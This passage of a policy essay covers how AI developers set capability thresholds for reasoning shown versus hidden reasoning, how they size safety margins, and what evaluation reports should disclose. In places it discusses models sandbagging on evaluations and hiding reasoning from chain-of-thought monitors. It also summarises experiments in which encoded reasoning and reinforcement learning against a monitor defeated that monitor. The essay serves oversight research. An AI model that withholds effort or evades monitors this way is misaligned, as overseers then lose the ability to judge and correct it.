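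None of the framework's High or Critical thresholds depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning, but in practice OpenAI increasingly relies on that reasoning being readable. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and actions. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. By November 2026, OpenAI was also evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The framework rewrite OpenAI announced in August could turn such evaluations into a threshold, and the company's later proposal for an industry standard also suggests that this may happen.

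Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to setting a trigger for reasoning that people can't read. Its September 2025 edition includes an exploratory approach to misalignment with two levels of *instrumental reasoning*, here meaning the ability to plan around one's own situation to reach a goal. At level 1, a model is aware enough of its circumstances and stealthy enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The suggested first safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's explicit reasoning. At level 2, the company can't rule this out even with such safeguards.

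A model could reach level 2 because it no longer needs to write its plans down, because it disguises its written reasoning, or because it acts in ways that a monitor misses for other reasons. A high no-CoT score on tests of stealth would therefore be a warning of level 2, but the framework doesn't define the level by such a score.

| Framework | Reasoning setting | Elicitation | Trigger for unreadable reasoning |
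|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in the thresholds | No fixed standard for risk reports | None among the thresholds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Most capable system settings | Approximates what a capable adversary could get | None among the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None in the thresholds | Adds suitable supporting software and tools | Indirect, through instrumental reasoning level 2 |

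### One threshold, two thresholds or a shrinking gap

The simplest proposal is to keep a single threshold on the best score. The best score can never be lower than the no-CoT score, so a model whose best score is below the threshold is below it on both. Developers also know how to measure the best score, and they can't bring a model under the threshold by running a poor no-CoT test. A supporter could add that any model over the threshold gets stronger safeguards, and that people can choose those safeguards case by case.

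Once a model has crossed the threshold, comparing only its best score with that threshold can miss an important change. Suppose the next model in the example solves 65 tasks with reasoning and 60 without it. Its best score has hardly changed, and a single threshold would show no difference, but a monitor that was useful for the first model would be nearly useless for the second. This problem matters more as leading models pass the thresholds, since OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical.

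A second threshold on the no-CoT score would catch this change. It follows directly from the first part of Schulz's safety argument, which, as Schulz points out, doesn't require the written reasoning to be a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The model may include irrelevant steps, or reason silently about harmless tasks, as long as it can't do the dangerous task without writing steps that the monitor can recognise.

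The objections to a second threshold, on the no-CoT score, are practical and serious. Nobody has a clean no-CoT test for long agentic tasks, because commands and their outputs store intermediate results. Under-elicitation and withheld effort both lower the score, which favours the developer. If the only threshold is on the best score, a developer who wants to claim safety has to argue against a high score that anyone with access can try to reproduce. Adding a second threshold lets the developer benefit from a low score that only unusually thorough testing could overturn. It is therefore worth having only if somebody checks the elicitation behind that score.

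The third proposal is to require the developer to investigate if the gap between the two scores shrinks from one model to the next. This trend can give early warning before either score is near a danger threshold, and nobody has to decide in advance how much ability without visible reasoning is dangerous.

But the gap can't replace a threshold on either score, as four imaginary models show.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Gap | Best score against 50 | No-CoT score against 50 |
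|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | Above | Above |
| B | 35 | 5 | 30 | Below | Below |
| C | 62 | 24 | 38 | Above | Below |
| D | 95 | 52 | 43 | Above | Above |

Models A and B have the same gap of 30 points, but model A can do most of the dangerous tasks without visible reasoning, while model B is below the threshold with or without it. If C is today's model and D is its successor, the gap has widened from 38 to 43 points, so a trigger based on a shrinking gap would not fire even though the no-CoT score more than doubled and crossed the threshold. Ratios have a similar problem. Model A solves two thirds as many tasks without visible reasoning as with it, and so does a harmless model that solves 15 with it and 10 without.

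A gap can also shrink for harmless reasons, such as a ceiling effect in the run with reasoning, or a better no-CoT test like the one that cut the gap from 53 to 38 tasks in the example. A shrinking gap is a good reason to look more closely, but I don't see how anyone could use it to decide on a release without also knowing the two scores.

Developers can also watch for changes in design before there is a score to compare. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. This would help with a model that feeds its internal state back into itself, because a no-CoT test requires a trained model. It wouldn't help with an ordinary model that gets better at answering immediately.

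The best approach is probably to set a threshold for each score and repeat the tests early if the design or the gap between the scores changes.

### How much margin to leave

A developer who waits until the measured score reaches 50 will act too late if the test missed something, or if the model improves before the next test. It can set an *alarm level* below the threshold to allow for both:

alarm level = *T* − *u* − *g*

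*T* is the threshold, *u* is an allowance for ability that the test failed to bring out, and *g* is the improvement expected before the next test. In the example, better prompts added eight tasks to the no-CoT score and fine-tuning added another seven, so ten is a reasonable guess for what a further method might find. If the previous model solved 10 tasks in an equally thorough no-CoT run six months earlier, another six months at that pace would add 14. The alarm level is then

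50 − 10 − 14 = 26

The model solved 24 tasks, just below the alarm level. If the previous model had solved only 4, the expected improvement would be 20 tasks and the alarm level would be 20, so a score of 24 would be above the alarm level.

The least well-supported number in this calculation is *g*. Anthropic's first policy required a similar margin, a "6x scaling buffer" meant to leave room for further growth in a model's training. Anthropic later admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal while abilities grew smoothly with scale. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. More time for testing makes *u* smaller, but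 it also gives the model longer to improve, which makes *g* larger.

The October 2024 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the number with a judgment. As of May 2025, the policy allowed the company to keep a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This avoids false precision, but an outsider can't check what distance counts as sufficient.

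The current policy includes the forecast in one of its thresholds. A model line meets the threshold for automated research if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on November 10, 2026, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the document accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model itself didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A developer can therefore declare a threshold met before any model's score reaches it. Such a forecast helps prevent a late reaction, but nobody can check it by repeating it, as they can with an evaluation.

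OpenAI allowed a margin for uncertainty about the present model in its handling of Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. OpenAI paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Caution turned out to be right in this case, but we can't infer from one case how often a developer who acts on "cannot rule out" will be acting on a false alarm.

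False alarms are common when a model's true success rate is just below the alarm level. If the alarm level is 26% and the model's true no-CoT success rate is 24%, it will reach the alarm level about 36% of the time on a fresh set of 100 tasks, but only about 7% of the time on a set of 1,000. A larger test is therefore sometimes better than a wider margin.

Margins that are too wide also have drawbacks. Extra monitoring uses computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%. Delays also help competitors who leave smaller margins. Mathur reports that when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety standards, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only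 a few months apart.

An overly cautious threshold can also reduce safety. Almost any capable model would set off an alarm at 5 in the example, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that always goes off. A developer might also abandon a working monitor for a weaker safeguard because the no-CoT score was slightly above the threshold. I would still accept a fairly wide margin for the second threshold, because no-CoT tests tend to underestimate capability and withheld effort can only make that worse. Anthropic acknowledges among the limitations of its August 2026 risk analysis that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

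### The verdict on 62 and 24

The score of 62% is above the threshold of 50%, so the developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability and has to provide the stronger safeguards. Sampling error doesn't change this conclusion, since the 95% interval around the score, about 52% to 71%, is entirely above the threshold. Under-elicitation doesn't change it either, because a better test could only raise the best score.

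The score without visible reasoning is 24, with an interval of about 17% to 33%. This score is below both the second threshold and the alarm level of 26, so the developer can count a chain-of-thought monitor among its safeguards. The developer should still check which 24 tasks the model can do without visible reasoning, because the low total is not reassuring if those tasks include every step of a complete attack.

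If the fine-tuned copy learned to do the seven extra tasks from its training, 17 is the fairer estimate for the released model, but the developer loses little by using 24, since both scores are below the alarm level. If only 24 had been above that level, it would have been safer to use 24 until the learning curve showed whether training had taught the copy those tasks.

Several findings would change the verdict:

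| New finding | Best score | Best no-CoT score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy trained on one bare answer solves 51 tasks without reasoning | Above | Above | The monitor can't be the main safeguard |
| The next model solves 70 with reasoning and 45 without it | Above | Below, but over the alarm level | The developer prepares other safeguards now |
| The monitor can't understand the model's written reasoning | Above | Below | The monitor fails although the score hasn't changed |
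| Faulty grading inflated the 62, and the correct score is 44 | Below | Below | Inability is arguable again, though with little margin |
| The developer publishes the weights | Above | Below | The second threshold stops mattering, because users needn't run a monitor |

The third row is easy to overlook because a no-CoT test can't detect the problem. The test measures whether the model needs to write, and a model may need to write but use text that nobody else can follow. Schulz mentions reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language, messages hidden in normal-looking text, and reasoning too alien to interpret. He also summarises experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models tried to get encoded reasoning past a monitor. Prompts with a specific plan sometimes worked, automated searches for better strategies worked more often, and enough reinforcement learning against the monitor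 defeated it completely. The developer in the example therefore needs to test the monitor separately, on the tasks between 24 and 62, before relying on the second verdict.

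## What an evaluation report should disclose

The developer in the example could truthfully publish any of three scores without visible reasoning: 9 from the first prompt, 17 from a better one, or 24 from a fine-tuned copy of the model. An outsider who sees only one score can't tell how thoroughly the developer searched for the model's best performance, and so can't judge a safety claim that depends on that search. The EU's Code of Practice and the main international guidance for outside evaluators cover much of the missing information, but neither explicitly calls for results on the same tasks with and without visible reasoning.

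### What existing standards ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is optional, although the Act itself is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026. According to a statement on the same site, the drafters of the safety and security chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

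Developers who sign the Code commit to elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, such as sandbagging. The suggested methods include fine-tuning and adjusting *test-time compute*, the computation a model may use while answering. For a reasoning model, that mostly means how long it may reason. Developers' elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could achieve.

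They must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report explains how they elicited the model's capabilities and how its scores compare across "evaluation settings", and it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code's examples of information the AI Office may need include a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

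A regulator could interpret "evaluation settings" to include whether reasoning is on or off. But the Code doesn't spell this out, so a developer could vary only the length of the reasoning and argue that it had complied. Under the Code, a developer can also skip outside evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than an earlier safe one on a set of lightweight benchmarks. If the developer runs those benchmarks only with reasoning, it could miss a large improvement in what the model can do without reasoning.

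American guidance is voluntary. NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the draft stresses documenting settings such as reasoning effort, and gives an example in which an agent has a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. The draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

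The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft and on work by the UK AI Security Institute. The Network's members are nine countries and the EU, and its advice to outside evaluators is not binding. *Best Practice* advises them to report reasoning effort and record which settings they tried and discarded, and it warns of under-elicitation. It comes closest to addressing sandbagging in its advice on models that behave differently when they detect a test, where it notes that a model may detect a test without writing that it has. It does not cover how to interpret results, the step at which a low score becomes a claim that the model lacks an ability.

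The Network also recommends a practice that it credits to the UK institute, which is to tune prompts on one part of the task set and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. With a set of 100 tasks, this could leave 25. A model that solved six of those would have a 95% interval of about 11% to 43%, compared with 17% to 33% for 24 out of 100. The developer in the example avoided this loss by choosing its prompts on separate tasks. (The Network does say that the number of tasks in each part matters more than the percentages.)

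METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also publish guidance, but neither can require developers to follow it. The Network refers evaluators of agents to METR's example protocol. In comments on an earlier draft about misuse, which Pulse Augur lists, METR also asked the US government for fuller guidance on elicitation.

### A precedent for reporting two scores

The research organisation FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish dangerous-capability results from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results indicate how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the later ones indicate whether the safeguards work.

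FAR.AI illustrated this with four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the original questions correctly. o1 would have looked like GPT-4o in a report on knowledge alone and like Gemini in a report on compliance alone. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated knowledge from the original questions, which were mild enough not to trigger refusals. It described its cut-offs for a worrying result as arbitrary.

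The argument also applies to scores with and without reasoning, because a reader who sees only one can miss what the other would show. If a model scores low after the developer adds safeguards, users will find it hard to get dangerous help, provided testers have attacked those safeguards properly. But a low no-CoT score doesn't give that assurance, since most users get the model with its reasoning switched on. It only suggests that a monitor would have visible reasoning to check.

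Refusals can lower a no-CoT score, so both halves of a paired reasoning test should use the helpful-only version of the model, and a separate test should measure the safeguards. The Code already requires developers to make a comparison close to FAR.AI's pair, between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model.

### What Meta disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. It marked five of them "Not Mentioned", including Meta for Llama 4. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is much more informative. It covers a 32-billion-parameter programming model. Meta published the model's weights after concluding that it added no serious risk beyond that of existing open models.

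Meta lists the settings for every model it tested and allowed each one up to 65,536 output tokens to avoid under-eliciting its reasoning. It gives confidence intervals for the chemistry and biology results and includes a table of refusal rates. For the hacking tests, it explains that a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, because a real attacker can also try repeatedly.

Meta also published results for six system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. On a test about human pathogens, the model scored between 28.9% and 34.0% depending on the prompt. Meta used no system prompt for its text-only chemistry and biology tests, and its main result on the pathogen test was 31.2%. The difference between that and the highest score is well within the margin of error, but readers can check this only because Meta published the other scores.

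For those chemistry and biology tests, Meta dropped the model's default prompt, which told it to reason before responding. Meta doesn't report how much the model reasoned without that prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the scores belong with the results with visible reasoning or with those without it.

Another part of the report shows that labels can mislead. In a test of honesty, the model scored 55.5% "with reasoning" and 44.8% "without reasoning". The model reasoned in both cases, and for the second score Meta hid the reasoning from the language model that graded the answers. Meta explains this, but someone who saw only the table's row labels would mistake the second score for a no-CoT result.

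Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a misuser would not be an expert in developing language models. It discloses this choice and says it intends to explore such training later. The assumption is optimistic for a model with public weights, because a single expert could fine-tune the model and share the result with everyone else. The report also contains no capability scores with reasoning blocked and no check for withheld effort. Meta needed these less than some developers do, because it didn't rely on a monitor to keep the model safe.

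### The contents of a paired report

A developer that bases a safety claim on a low no-CoT score should disclose at least the items below. Items marked "Synthesis" follow from research on how no-CoT tests go wrong; neither the Code nor the Network's document states them.

| Item | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks in both runs | Different tasks could create a gap by themselves | Synthesis |
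| Reasoning budget | A low limit can cut off reasoning before the answer | Network |
| How the evaluator blocked reasoning | A model with its thinking block off can still reason in its reply | Synthesis |
| Leakage checks | Undetected reasoning makes the no-CoT score too high | Synthesis |
| Worked examples and filler tried | They show how hard the evaluator looked for the ability | Network for settings in general, synthesis for filler |
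| Fine-tuning | Prompts alone may miss an ability | Code |
| Refusals, counted separately | A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability | Network for checking, synthesis for a separate count |
| Attempts per task | More attempts can raise the score | Network |
| Paired counts with intervals | Totals don't show which tasks need reasoning | Network for intervals, synthesis for paired counts |
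| Checks for withheld effort | A model may score low on purpose | Code for minimising sandbagging, synthesis for listing each check |
| Exact claim | Readers need to know what the scores do not cover | Synthesis |

Giving a model more attempts with reasoning than without can make reasoning look more useful than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, whether or not it reasons. If a developer gives it ten independent attempts at each task with reasoning, it should solve about 65% of the tasks at least once, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. If the developer gives it only one attempt without reasoning, its expected score is 10%. The report would then show a 55-point gap due entirely to the number of attempts.

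A developer can calculate the intervals with the simple methods described earlier or with the statistical model in NIST's AI 800-3, which often measures uncertainty more precisely.

For the invented example, the completed report might look like this. Some details, such as the refusals, are new.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The same 100 proxy tasks in both runs |
| Reasoning budget | Up to 32,000 tokens, a limit that no reply reached |
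| Blocking | Thinking block off, reply prefilled with "Answer:", limit of 20 tokens |
| Leakage | Evaluators read all 100 no-CoT replies and found no working |
| Examples and filler | Ten worked examples and several kinds of filler, chosen on separate tasks; score rose from 9 to 17 |
| Fine-tuning | A copy trained on 2,000 answers without reasoning solved 24 |
| Refusals | None with reasoning, 2 without |
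| Attempts | One per task in each run |
| Scores and 95% intervals | 62 with reasoning (52% to 71%), 24 without (17% to 33%) |
| Paired counts | 23 solved both ways, 39 only with reasoning, 1 only without, 37 neither way |
| Withheld effort | Training on one bare answer brought no clear gain; other checks found nothing suspicious |

If the copy could have solved the two tasks it refused, its no-CoT score would be 26, exactly the developer's alarm level. Readers would not see this if the report counted the refusals as ordinary failures.

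The last item, the exact claim, is the easiest to get wrong. A developer with these results might write:

> Testing shows that the model cannot perform dangerous tasks without visible reasoning, so our monitor will catch any attempt.

The data support something narrower:

> The model solved 62 of 100 proxy tasks with visible reasoning, and a copy fine-tuned to give immediate answers solved 24. Provided the model was trying, it probably needs written reasoning for many of the tasks it can do.

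The narrower sentence drops "cannot" because the copy solved 24 tasks, including 23 of the 62 that the model could do with reasoning (37%, with an interval of about 26% to 50%). On those 23 tasks, a monitor might have had no reasoning to read. The sentence also uses "proxy tasks", because nobody tested the tasks they stand in for, and leaves out the claim about the monitor, which needs a separate test.

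### Cost, secrecy and hidden reasoning

The second run in paired testing takes little compute. If a model writes 10,000 tokens per task when it reasons and 20 when it answers immediately, the no-CoT run generates one five-hundredth as much text. Finding good prompts, fine-tuning copies and checking for withheld effort take more work, because they need skilled people's time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and the Network says it is still an open question which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritize.

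A sensible limit is to require the full set of checks only from developers who want credit for a low no-CoT score. A developer who relies on other safeguards could run a basic no-CoT test and label it as basic. The full requirement would then fall mainly on the few companies that build the most capable models and rely on monitors. The Code already lets small and medium-sized companies report in less detail.

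An attacker could also use a published list of the 24 tasks that the model can do silently to find requests that might get past a monitor that reads only reasoning. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. The totals and settings reveal much less, so developers can usually publish those and give the sensitive material to a government body. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report, except where national security law requires redactions.

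The United States has a similar route. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. Developers often give the government's testers models with reduced or no safeguards. The testing centre, CAISI, has since become CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The drawback of confidential disclosure is that the public must trust that the government looked carefully. When Anthropic gave neither maths horizon for Mythos Preview, outside readers could not check that part of its argument.

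Outside testers who switch reasoning off may not know whether the model still reasoned out of sight, as with GPT-5.5's near-perfect arithmetic. They should report such a result as "reasoning setting off, unverified". They should also name the provider, because its set-up can also affect the score.

A failure can be informative even when no one has verified that the model didn't reason. If the test was otherwise sound, a model that may have reasoned in secret and still failed would probably also have failed without reasoning. A success is more ambiguous, because hidden reasoning may have produced it.

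Better access would remove much of this uncertainty. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers standardise meaningful access for independent evaluators and ensure that models' reasoning stays readable. Under the Code, developers are to give evaluation teams, including outside ones, adequate access to the model, which may include access to its chains of thought. A developer unwilling to show its model's reasoning could at least report how many tokens the model generated between the question and the answer. For a no-CoT run, that number should be zero, apart from any fixed formatting tokens, and disclosing it would not reveal what the model writes when it does reason.
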